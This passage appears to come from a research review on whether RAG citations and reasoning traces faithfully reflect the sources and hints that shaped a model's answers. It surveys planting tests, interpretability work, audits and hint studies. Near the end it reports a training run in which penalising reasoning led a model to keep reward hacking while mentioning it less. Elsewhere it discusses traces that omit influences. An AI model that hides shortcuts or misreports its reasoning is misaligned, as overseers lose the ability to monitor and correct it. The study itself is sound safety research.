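Wallat and colleagues derive two conditions that a faithful citation should meet. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its answer or turn to other evidence. If someone adds irrelevant material elsewhere and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay where it was. They tested the second condition on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained specifically for RAG:

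1. The model answers a question from five Wikipedia passages and marks which words each citation covers. These are usually short phrases, such as "Emperor penguin".
2. The experimenters copy one of these phrases to the end of another passage.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its input.
4. The experimenters check whether it now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

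It did so in 12% of cases when the altered passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but uncited, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else. These rates cover only the 63–70% of new answers in which the phrase reappeared.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. (This is a different Khan from the study of real outlets and shops.) They made the model end every sentence with exactly one citation, and they planted the four consecutive words from the sentence that had the most characters.

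In one case, the model was asked who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article about him, one of five passages in its input. Another passage summarised the plot of a Batman cartoon episode in which the Joker appears. When the experimenters added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of that summary, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, even though the passage about Ledger was still in its input.

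The table shows how often the citation moved to a passage that the model had retrieved but not cited.

| Question set | Passages from | Claims tested | Citation moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 864 | 2.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven, though the three sets together give 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. They can't explain why the rate was so much lower for web pages, where the answers were also longer, and they sensibly warn against treating one dataset's rate as a property of the model.

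The 14.0% is also far below the 57% for Command R+ on Natural Questions, probably in part because of the citation format. Command R+ can attach several citations to one phrase, so it could cite the altered passage alongside the original and still be counted in the test. With only one citation per sentence, the altered passage has to replace the original. The models and the length of the planted phrase also differ.

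### A control that reversed one result

A raw rate shows how often the model cites the altered passage, but some of those citations might have occurred without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract a baseline:

Effect of planting = P(cites the passage, words planted) − P(cites the passage, words removed)

The baseline is zero for the uncited passages in the table. Removing the four words restores the original input, and because the model always chose its most probable next token, it would repeat its original answer, which didn't cite the passage for that claim.

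The result is very different for passages that the first answer had already cited for a different sentence. Their baseline citation rate is 100%, because the first answer cited all of them. If a citation to one of them anywhere in the new answer counts, the rate is 79–90%, which would look like widespread post-rationalization without the baseline. Subtracting the baseline gives an effect of −10 to −21 percentage points.

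That doesn't mean the planted words made citations less likely, because a rate that starts at 100% can only fall, and almost any edit will cause some answers to drop a citation. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations on the sentence the words came from, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points. The correction probably doesn't overturn the 55% that Wallat and colleagues reported for this kind of passage, since they seem to have looked for the citation on the matching phrase.

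A control that adds four unrelated words is still missing. Removing the planted words only shows what happens without an edit, and small changes to a prompt can alter a model's output for no good reason. The nearest evidence is a condition in which Khan and Bhuyan replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question and planted nothing. Across all the models they tested, the sentence cited that passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases. Citations therefore probably rarely move by accident, although a passage on the wrong subject is less likely to be cited than a relevant one.

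### Agents rewarded for correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Their developers trained all three from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, mainly with rewards for correct final answers. None of them cited more faithfully than the original model by this test. On Natural Questions, the citation moved in 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of claims, compared with 14.0% for the original model. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did worse than the original model, at 5.9% compared with 2.9%.

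The conclusion that this training "teaches it nothing about citing honestly" is too strong. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, so with a starting rate of 14%, an improvement of almost half could go unnoticed. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse.

The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages, whereas they normally run their own searches. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the original model, so the comparison doesn't cover quite the same questions. Still, the result isn't surprising, because a reward that ignores citations doesn't directly train a model to improve them.

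### Does a moved citation show that the first one was unfaithful?

In the Heath Ledger case, the model may have had the answer before retrieval and cited the first passage without using it, but the test can't establish this.

Qwen could have taken Ledger's name from the article about him and then chosen the citation by matching words. This method is careless, but when nobody has planted anything, it will often lead back to the passage the answer came from. Similarly, a historian might take a fact from a book and later find the page by searching her notes for a phrase. She would cite the book she had used, but if someone then pasted the phrase into her notes on another book, she might cite that one instead.

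Citations that don't move aren't necessarily faithful either. A model could answer every question from memory and then cite the passage that best supports each answer. Planting a few words in another passage would rarely change its citations, yet all of them would be unfaithful. The share of citations that move could therefore be higher or lower than the share that the model post-rationalized.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the altered passage does contain the planted words, so even the second citation could come from a model following the instruction to answer from the passages. In the Ledger case, the cartoon summary already mentioned the Joker and now ended with "Heath Ledger plays the", which gives the claim some support, though weak. Khan and Bhuyan didn't check by hand how often this explanation applies.

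A more direct test would be to change the actor's name in the passage about Ledger and see whether the answer changed with it. This is the first of the two conditions that Wallat and colleagues propose, and neither planting study tested it. Many of the questions are about well-known facts, so a good share of the answers may well have come from memory, but these experiments don't show how many did.

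The distinction also matters for training. Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalising a model whenever its citation follows planted words. This could make citations harder to manipulate, and probably more often correct. But a model could avoid the penalty by matching passages to sentences more carefully, without using its sources any more than before.

The test shows that a few matching words can determine which passage is cited, even when a much better passage is available. A citation is therefore weak evidence that the model used the cited passage.

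### How one small model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it simple factual questions, each with a one-sentence document. For the capital of Uganda, the document was either "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" or an irrelevant sentence with the same structure. The prompt told the model to cite the document only for information it got from there. The analysis used questions on which the model clearly preferred to cite the relevant document and not the irrelevant one.

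They then used activation patching, which copies the model's internal state at one point from one run into the other. They measured how strongly the model preferred to open a citation bracket rather than end the sentence, and scored each copy as

(preference after copying − preference with irrelevant document) / (preference with relevant document − preference with irrelevant document)

A score of 1 means that the copied state fully restored the preference for citing, and 0 means it had no effect.

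Copying the model's internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citing behaviour, even though the question is identical in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model marks Uganda as something the document also mentions, and that later layers use this mark to determine whether to cite. Many components contribute to the behaviour. Corrupting one in the middle layers removed more than 60% of it, but no single component could produce most of it alone.

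If the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it, its internal state at the answer, "Kampala", should matter a great deal to whether it cites, but it wasn't among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss therefore suggest that a shortcut based on matching names may determine whether the model cites, in parallel with the process that produces the answer.

Two different shortcuts could lead a model to cite a page it didn't use. It could match a name in the question to a name in the document, or match the answer's words to a passage.

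The evidence for two separate processes is suggestive at best. van Dort and Heuss acknowledge that they didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how far the processes overlap. They also describe late signals gathering at the end of the answer, so position has some relevance. Another result hints at an overlap. When they amplified the citing components on questions that require several documents, the share of correct answers rose from 55% to 64%, which is hard to explain if those components only handled citations.

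*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises the study as finding that the decision to cite a passage is separable from whether the passage was the source. That conclusion is too strong for an experiment that used one small model and one-sentence documents.

### Uncited documents that may have mattered

A list of citations can also leave out documents that affected the answer. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) presents a single example, in which a small Qwen model was given ten documents and asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence.

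Faizan and Alharthi then removed each document in turn and regenerated the answer. They classed one of the cited documents as used and the other as only weakly influential, but they classed seven of the eight uncited documents as influential. They suggest that passages about other American filmmakers helped stabilise the answer.

That would be a striking gap between citations and influence, but the measurement can't support it. The score for each document is

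0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in the set of citations)

where each change runs from 0 to 1. "Yes" and "Both were American" have no words in common, so switching between them would count as the largest possible change in wording although the meaning is the same. The threshold for influence is normally the median score for that question, so about half the documents will count as influential however little they matter.

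The average score, 0.97 out of a possible 1, is also a problem. For ten documents to average 0.97, each must score at least 0.7. By this measure, then, even the cited document with "weak" influence changed the output a great deal, only slightly less than the others did. Removing almost any document seems to have led the model to reword its reply, but nothing indicates that its answer about the directors' nationality ever changed.

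Faizan and Alharthi also ran a larger test of 7,405 questions, in which the model's citations scored 71.6% for agreement with the benchmark's evidence and 53.5% of its answers were correct. They switched off the removal step because of its cost, so this test measured whether the model cited the expected documents but provides no evidence of which documents it used.

### Which of two supporting pages gets the credit

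Several retrieved pages often support the same sentence. Citing any of them would be correct, so the model's choice shows what influences citation besides support. Earlier experiments showed that source names and authorship labels have some influence. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) tested the effects of layout and position.

GPT-5.4 answered 129 everyday questions by searching the web, and everything it read was saved. From these records, 113 pairs of pages were selected in which both pages came from the same search and supported the same fact. A human reviewer later confirmed 103 of the pairs. Each record was then replayed up to the final answer, with only the order of the two pages or the layout of one of them changed, and the model wrote the answer again.

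For the layout test, another model rewrote one page of each pair as continuous prose and as structured text with headings, short paragraphs and lists or a table. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer (95% interval 0.20 to 0.84). In one pair, about the rule that a passport must be valid for six months, the rewritten page received no citations as prose and three or four when structured, while the other page was cited either way.

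The answers didn't contain more citations in total, so the structured page received a larger share of them. But layout had no clear effect on whether the page was cited at all, a rate that rose by 4.5 points with an interval from −1.4 to 10.4. The two versions also differed slightly in wording. When Selvam and Ghosh kept the same words and put each sentence on its own line in a list, the benefit was unstable and reversed in a repeated subset, so adding bullet points alone doesn't reliably bring a page more citations.

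GPT-5.4 cited 85.1% of the pages that came first in a search and 42.8% of those that came fifth, a gap of 42.3 percentage points. This gap partly reflects quality, because search engines try to put the best pages first. When Selvam and Ghosh swapped the two pages in a pair, the higher position raised the chance of a citation by 7.9 points, which wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests. In 56 further pairs, the effect was 0.0.

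These figures aren't directly comparable, because many swaps moved a page by only one or two places. A fair comparison would use only swaps between first and fifth place. The effect was 30 points across the ten such pairs in the main experiment and close to zero across the nine in the follow-up. Position probably matters less than the raw gap implies, but there are too few pairs to estimate how much less.

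Citations also vary by chance. When the model rewrote 120 of the answers from identical input, whether it cited the page changed in 15% of them, and the number of citations changed in 38%. A missing citation in a single answer is therefore weak evidence that the page played no role.

Selvam and Ghosh say they measured visible credit, not reliance. The half citation a page gains from better layout doesn't necessarily mean the model relied on the page more. But someone who counts citations to judge how much an answer relied on each page would reach a different conclusion after a change of layout.

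### Deployed search assistants

Audits of commercial systems measure correctness and source quality. They provide almost no evidence on faithfulness because auditors can't remove a page from a search engine's results and rerun the search.

In the largest recent audit, *Verified Misguidance* (2026), Seo, Jeong and colleagues put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity between March 26 and April 9, 2026. They downloaded the cited pages where they could, and had another model judge 761,495 citations. In 30.6% of them, the page didn't support the text that cited it. In most of these cases the page contained none of the claims, although the paper describes these citations as distorting their sources.

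They also rated whether each type of source suited its subject. A personal blog, for example, might be fine on cooking but not on medicine. By this standard, 27.1% of citations were to unsuitable sources. The two kinds of failure didn't go together:

| Model | Page did not support the text | Unsuitable type of source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% |
| All ten models | 30.6% | 27.1% |

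Low failure rates per citation still affect many answers. The cited page failed to support the text in 13.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's citations, but with an average of 12.7 citations per answer, 62.9% of its answers had at least one such failure.

The comparison between companies needs caution, because Seo and colleagues extracted the cited text differently for different companies. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the two sentences before each citation. The first of those sentences may come from a different source, which would make a correct citation look unsupported. For Anthropic, they took the "cited_text" field, which in Anthropic's search tool contains a short quotation from the web page, not a sentence from the answer. If they used the field as they describe, they were partly comparing pages with their own text, which would make Claude look much better than it is.

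Seo and colleagues call all their rates conservative lower bounds. This is reasonable for unsuitable sources, since forums and blogs were the hardest pages to download. But for unsupported text, the two-sentence rule pushes the rate up, so 30.6% could be too high.

They also used the companies' programming interfaces, which can behave differently from the products most people use. *Sources of Truth* (2026) sent 1,140 mental-health prompts to both and got 14.0 citations per response from the products and 9.4 from the interfaces. GPT-5.4-mini searched the web for only about half of the prompts and cited 31 websites in the whole audit, while ChatGPT cited 641 in English alone. Google's and Perplexity's products gave results much closer to those from their interfaces.

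Audits of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, differ widely on how often the cited sources support the claims. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which one claim in nine lacked support in the cited sources. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 Overviews on medical questions and found that around half of the statements with citations lacked adequate support. It also found that 21% of all statements were factual but had no citation.

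Medical questions may be harder, but the method of checking probably explains a good part of the difference. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that such rates mean little unless readers know how the citations were checked. Checking a claim against only the beginning of a passage, for example, can raise the apparent rate of unsupported citations severalfold. Neither one in nine nor one in two should be taken as the error rate for AI Overviews.

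In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union had already found significant issues in 45% of 2,709 AI answers about the news, with sourcing the biggest weakness, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*. That study covered several kinds of error, and the 2026 audits examined different questions, so the figures can't show whether citations have improved. Companies have also replaced many of the models that Seo and colleagues tested in the spring.

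Experts can judge individual sources better than a fixed table of source types can. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) had five specialists review answers from an Icelandic public information service about the European Union before its relaunch. The service used Google's Gemini models to answer 287 questions, once from its own archive and once by searching the web. The specialists objected to at least one source in 65 of the 187 web-search answers they reviewed (35%), nearly always because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged sources from the archive far less often, and only for being out of date.

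In the web-search answers, fluency and relevance to the question did not predict whether the sources were sound. Adding a list of trusted websites to the prompt also helped little, raising the share of citations to those websites from 12% to 21%.

Systems that divide work among several agents can introduce further citation errors. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced mistakes through one such system, AI-Q. In one case, an agent noted that public pension reserve funds hold about 9% of their portfolios in infrastructure. It had found the figure in other documents but cited only an OECD report, which didn't support it. The agent writing the final answer then repeated the note accurately. Checking the answer against the note would have found nothing wrong, and the mistake was revealed only by comparing the note with the OECD report.

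## Explanations and reasoning traces as reports of what was used

A citation links a page to a sentence but doesn't show how much the page affected the answer. A user can ask the model which document most influenced its answer, or read its reasoning trace if the product shows one. Researchers have checked both kinds of report by removing documents or planting misleading ones.

### Naming the document that mattered most

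Naphade gave Llama-3.1-70B all the documents for each of 200 yes-or-no questions from GroupQA and required it to name the document whose removal would change its decision most. The model named the document with the largest leave-one-out influence, in either direction, 26% of the time.

With about nine documents per question, guessing would succeed about 11% of the time. The margin of error on 200 questions is roughly six points, so the model did better than chance, but it was still wrong about three times in four.

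One objection is that the documents may have had too little influence for any of them to stand out. The paper reports that supplying all the documents moved this model's probability by only 0.0074 on average. If nine documents together change the probability so little, the difference in influence between the first and second may be noise, yet a model that named the second would get no credit.

The reported average shift of 0.0074 is probably too low, though. Naphade defines it as the average size of the shift in either direction, but it matches the difference between the average probability of "Yes" without documents (0.681) and with them (0.688), where rises and falls cancel out. Another passage in the paper gives 0.074. The documents also flipped 12.1% of the model's answers, and the paper's trend line across ten models implies a shift of about 0.12 for a model of this size. Even a shift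 of 0.12 spread over nine documents could leave many near-ties, so the test would be more informative if it covered only questions where one document clearly had more effect than the others.

The scoring may also mark reasonable answers as wrong. Suppose the model answers "Yes" with probability 0.70. Removing a supporting document lowers this to 0.55, and removing an opposing one raises it to 0.90. The opposing document has the larger effect, so the scoring rule treats it as the correct answer. But removing it only makes "Yes" more likely, so a model asked which removal would change its decision could reasonably name the supporting document.

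Naphade also compared answers given with and without step-by-step reasoning. The average probability of "Yes" differed by less than half a percentage point, which Naphade takes as a sign that the reasoning mostly rationalises an answer the model already had. This average has the same weakness, because increases on many questions could cancel out decreases on many others.

### Removing articles from a forecaster's prompt

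Forecasts suit this kind of test because a stated probability can move a little when one source is removed. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to predict real events from news articles in its prompt. They removed one article at a time, making 1,303 removals across 354 questions, and averaged the stated probability over three answers with and without the article.

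If an article moved the forecast and the trace reported its role, the trace should change when the article is removed. Traces also vary between runs of the same prompt, so the researchers measured how much the wording changed beyond that variation. Of the 460 removals that moved the forecast by more than 0.05, 107 (23%) left the reasoning unchanged by this measure. Across all removals, the correlation between the change in the forecast and the change in the reasoning was only 0.215.

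Some of the 107 cases may be false alarms, in which the article had no effect and the trace would not be expected to change. If the stated probability has a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs, the difference between two averages of three answers has a standard error of about 0.08, so a shift of 0.05 could easily be chance.

Some reasoning traces may be accurate but incomplete. Suppose five articles report that a candidate is ahead, and removing one lowers the forecast from 0.70 to 0.62. The trace could include "the candidate is ahead" in both cases without showing how much the removed article added. A measure based on wording can't distinguish this trace from one that gives an unrelated reason.

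### Planting a misleading article

Sarfati and colleagues then did the reverse, adding one misleading article to the prompts for 489 questions. They used Claude Sonnet both to write the article and to judge whether each trace mentioned it.

| | Reasoning mentions the article | Reasoning doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast follows the article** | 81.2% | 2.5% |
| **Forecast resists it** | 14.7% | 1.6% |

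The model therefore nearly always disclosed the planted article, but it also accepted it far too readily. According to the researchers, it treated any plausible article as strong evidence, whatever its quality. Disclosure doesn't justify this deference to retrieved text, but a reader of the trace could at least see which article to check.

The 23% and the 2.5% are not directly comparable, so they don't show that models omit real sources more often than fake ones. The 23% is a share of the removals that moved the forecast, while the 2.5% is a share of all the questions, including those where the forecast did not follow the article. Excluding those questions gives 2.9%, but the measures still differ. The first test counted a trace as silent if its wording hardly changed, while the second counted a question as silent only if none of its three traces mentioned the article. (Counting traces separately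 gives 3.8%.) A planted article that contradicts the others is also easier to single out than one of several that agree.

### What the internal probe added

The researchers also trained a probe on the model's internal state to estimate whether a forecast would turn out correct. When they removed or planted an article, the probe's estimate tended to move with the stated probability. The correlation was 0.565, and the direction matched in 83.6% of cases. Among the 107 removals that left the reasoning unchanged, the direction matched in 78.5%.

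In most of the silent cases, something inside the model had changed that the trace didn't show. This supports the removal test by making it less likely that the silent cases are all random variation in the stated number. But Sarfati and colleagues go too far in calling the probe a "lie detector". The probe estimates the chance that the forecast is correct, and the stated probability is the model's own estimate of the same thing, so the two should move together. The probe doesn't identify which article caused the change, and it can't show that the model misrepresented anything.

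On average, the probe moved less in silent cases than in other cases where the forecast changed by the same amount (0.065 compared with 0.088). The researchers infer that the model processes the two kinds of case differently. Alternatively, a larger share of the silent cases may be chance shifts in the stated probability, which would not move the probe.

A further experiment suggests why a trace can omit an influence. The researchers had a larger forecaster, with 32 billion parameters, answer without reasoning. On 67% of the test questions, it gave the answer it most often gave after reasoning, and it stated nearly the same confidence. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. The articles therefore seem to have much of their effect while the model reads the prompt. A trace written afterwards could still describe that effect correctly, but the model can reach its answer without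 describing it.

### Is a trace unfaithful if it omits a hint?

Many studies of reasoning traces use hints instead of documents. The experimenter adds a line to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", and selects the cases where the model switches to C. The trace counts as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the professor. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) starts from an earlier study in which, by this standard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

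In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (December 2025), Zaman and Srivastava objected that leaving something out is different from misreporting it. A trace condenses a very large computation into a few sentences and can't include every factor. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80% of the traces did not mention the hint that had changed the answer. They then offered three kinds of evidence that many of these traces were faithful in another sense.

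First, the traces often mattered to the answer. When the researchers replaced a trace with "...", the answer changed in more than 20% of these cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. In a separate test, they trained models to forget individual reasoning steps. For one model, at least half of the traces tested contained a step that changed the answer when the model forgot it.

The researchers also tested whether models mention hints if they get more attempts. They generated 128 answers per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. For the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 0.9 in Gemma-3-4B with 16 traces but stayed below 0.5 in the other two models. The chance barely rose with more traces for two less conspicuous hints, an answer key in the question's metadata and black squares marking the answer.

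This evidence is weak, because the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of attempts whatever the reason for the omissions. If a model mentions the hint in a fraction p of its traces, the chance that at least one of k traces mentions it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.13 and k = 16, this formula gives about 0.89. A model could get close to Gemma's score while leaving the professor out of 87% of its traces, and users normally see one trace, not sixteen. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the differences between hints count against this simple explanation. But if p were 0.005 for a less conspicuous hint, the formula would give only 0.08, so different rates of mention are enough to produce one steep curve and one nearly flat one.

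The third kind of evidence is the best. They separated the hint's effect on the answer into two parts:

Direct effect = P(C, hint added, original trace) − P(C, no hint, original trace)

Indirect effect = P(C, no hint, trace written under the hint) − P(C, no hint, original trace)

For example, suppose C has probability 0.10 without the hint. If the hint is added but the original trace is kept, the probability rises to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. If the hint is left out but the original trace is replaced with one the model wrote after seeing the hint, the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.30. The professor hint had an indirect effect above zero in all three small models on all three sets of questions, so it changed the answer partly through the traces, even though they never mentioned the professor.

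That settles less for someone asking about sources. A trace might argue for C entirely from chemistry, and the argument might raise the probability of C. A reader would then conclude that chemistry led the model to C, when the model would have chosen another answer without the professor's hint. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint test is a "useful reporting measure" but object to treating it as a measure of faithfulness in general. Reporting is what matters for stated reliance, so the hint test measures the right property, even if "unfaithful" is the wrong word for a trace that fails it.

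### How often models acknowledge an expert

Young ran the largest of these hint tests, with 12 open-weight reasoning models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The table shows two measures of how often the traces acknowledged five of the hints. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint. The second began with a search for phrases such as "the professor said", and a panel of three other models reviewed only the traces without a match.

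| Hint | Claude's judgment | Phrase matching, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the grading system expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap between the measures is largest for the expert's opinion, an authority cue. This is probably because in many traces the model mentions the professor without giving the professor's opinion as a reason for its answer. A model could write that the professor favours C, work through the chemistry, and conclude on that basis that C is right. That trace would include the professor's opinion but be misleading about its role in the answer. It would resemble the traces in which the model questioned an impossible statistic and then adopted the analyst's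 figure anyway.

As judged by Claude, the rate at which models acknowledged hints, across all hints, ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of this variation. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, far above the 39% in the earlier study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model. A rate from one hint study is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would acknowledge a named source in ordinary use.

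Many users see only the final answer, which can be much less informative than the trace. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement, but the prompt told them to select one of four options, and a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, add that some companies release a summary instead of the trace, and that the summary can omit hesitations and corrections or make the reasoning look tidier than it was.

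A reasoning trace can mention a source and still misdescribe how it affected the answer. Li and colleagues told DeepSeek-14B that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. In one case, the model had correctly answered that a speech by Pope Urban II about Jerusalem concerned pilgrimage, but it switched to trade routes when told that a "Stanford professor" preferred that option. In a small selected set of cases, 73% of the traces mentioned the expert. The researchers tried seven activation-patching tests, but none isolated a specific place in the model where the endorsement took effect, so they couldn't check whether the traces described that effect correctly.

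They also found that GPT-5.4, given the question, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer, correctly identified which of 22 answers the hint had changed. A rule based only on the final answer did equally well, because every changed answer was the hinted one. The result therefore doesn't show that the trace was useful, and a reviewer can easily credit a trace with information that came from somewhere else.

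### Reports that match behaviour, and training that improves them

In the tests so far, models had to volunteer an influence or pick one document from a list. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can quantify what drives their choices, with more encouraging results. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters with randomly assigned preferences. For example, Macbeth was choosing a flat, and his preferences were weights between −100 and 100 on five attributes, such as ceiling height. The training examples included the choices but not the weights.

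The researchers estimated the weights each model had learned from 50 new choices per character. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. This gives stated and revealed preferences on the same scale:

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
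| After learning the preferences from choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on accurate reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from what most people want in a flat, as the first row shows. Training on accurate reports for half the characters improved the reports for the other half. It also improved the reports for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers hadn't set, where the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. Common sense could explain some of the accuracy in that test, since a model can guess what a character would value and may base its choices on the same guess.

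Correlations of 0.54 and 0.74 mean that the reports account for about 29% and 55% of the variation in the actual weights. Reports this accurate would be a useful but rough guide to a model's general preferences, including a preference for one kind of source, but they wouldn't show that a model can report what happened in a single answer. A model could have learned "Macbeth likes high ceilings" as a fact during training and repeated it later, without access to how it makes a particular choice. Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility and take no position on whether the models introspect.

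*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, August 2026) came closer to questions about individual answers. Its benchmark includes questions such as whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's answer, and which part of the prompt would affect the output most if removed. The second is close to the question in the GroupQA test.

Even strong models failed on simple cases. When the researchers added a short misleading statement to a school maths problem whose answer is 623, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine runs out of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. When asked whether the statement would change their answer, both models replied that it wouldn't.

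Raw accuracy is misleading on these questions. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, it can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that uses only the overall rates, not the details of each case. Current models beat this rule overall by a limited margin. Reinforcement learning that rewarded predictions matching the model's measured behaviour raised the combined score in all three open-weight models they trained. It also often helped on kinds of question absent from the training, which training a model to imitate correct answers didn't reliably do.

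### Does the report come from looking inward?

If models had special access to what drives their answers, each should predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. One pair of models showed it, but after training, Qwen sometimes predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. The improvement from training may therefore come largely from learning how language models in general respond to edits.

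Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are more sceptical. One of the claims they examine in *Can LLMs Introspect?* is about knowledge conflict. An earlier study gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly the models' internal states favoured the remembered answer and the supplied one. The models could partly predict these strengths from examples, which the study presented as evidence of introspection.

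Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on nothing but the initial numerical representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifiers had no access to the models' later processing and didn't even see that the prompt contained an error. They did at least as well as the models:

| Accuracy at predicting one of three levels | Model | Classifier with two names |
|---|---|---|
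| Llama-3-70B, strength of the remembered answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama-3-70B, strength of the supplied answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma-3-27B, strength of the remembered answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-27B, strength of the supplied answer | 42% | 50% |

The comparison isn't quite even, since the classifiers could learn from several hundred examples and the models saw only 30. But it shows that the names alone contain enough information to do this well. Some facts are probably harder to override than others, and a model could learn which ones without inspecting itself. The experiment therefore doesn't demonstrate introspection, though it doesn't rule it out either.

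Singh and colleagues also revisited experiments in which models detect that someone has altered their internal state. Four open-weight models often gave the same report of tampering in response to an unusual prompt, so they may be detecting that something is odd without identifying its source. Singh and colleagues consider the controls in the study of random preferences strong, but agree that the reports there could come from stored knowledge.

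For an ordinary user, whether a report is right matters more than where it comes from. If a model correctly predicts that its answer would change without the government page, the prediction is useful even if another model could have made it. Where the report comes from becomes important when nobody can check it by experiment. A report based on general patterns will tend to describe what models usually do with government pages, so it will be least reliable when this model did something unusual.

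### When a penalty reaches the written reasoning

Training can also make stated reliance worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking reached the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

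- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone judging the run by the reasoning alone would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacks continued at about the same rate, which is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning caused the decline. But this was only one small run, and the 26% measures signs of hacking rather than confirmed cases.

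The result isn't surprising, because a model can avoid a penalty triggered by what it writes either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them, and the second can be easier. Penalising only the final answer may not be entirely safe either. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* explains that because a model writes its answer after its reasoning, harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer could also reinforce that kind of reasoning.

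The same problem could arise if a developer tried to improve a model's use of sources by penalising traces that include "I'll go with the forum post". The model might consult better sources, or it might keep using the forum post and stop mentioning it. If the developer instead rewarded mentions of government pages, the model could name such a page whether or not it had used it. No experiment described here tested either policy on sources, but Google's figures are a good reason to expect these problems.

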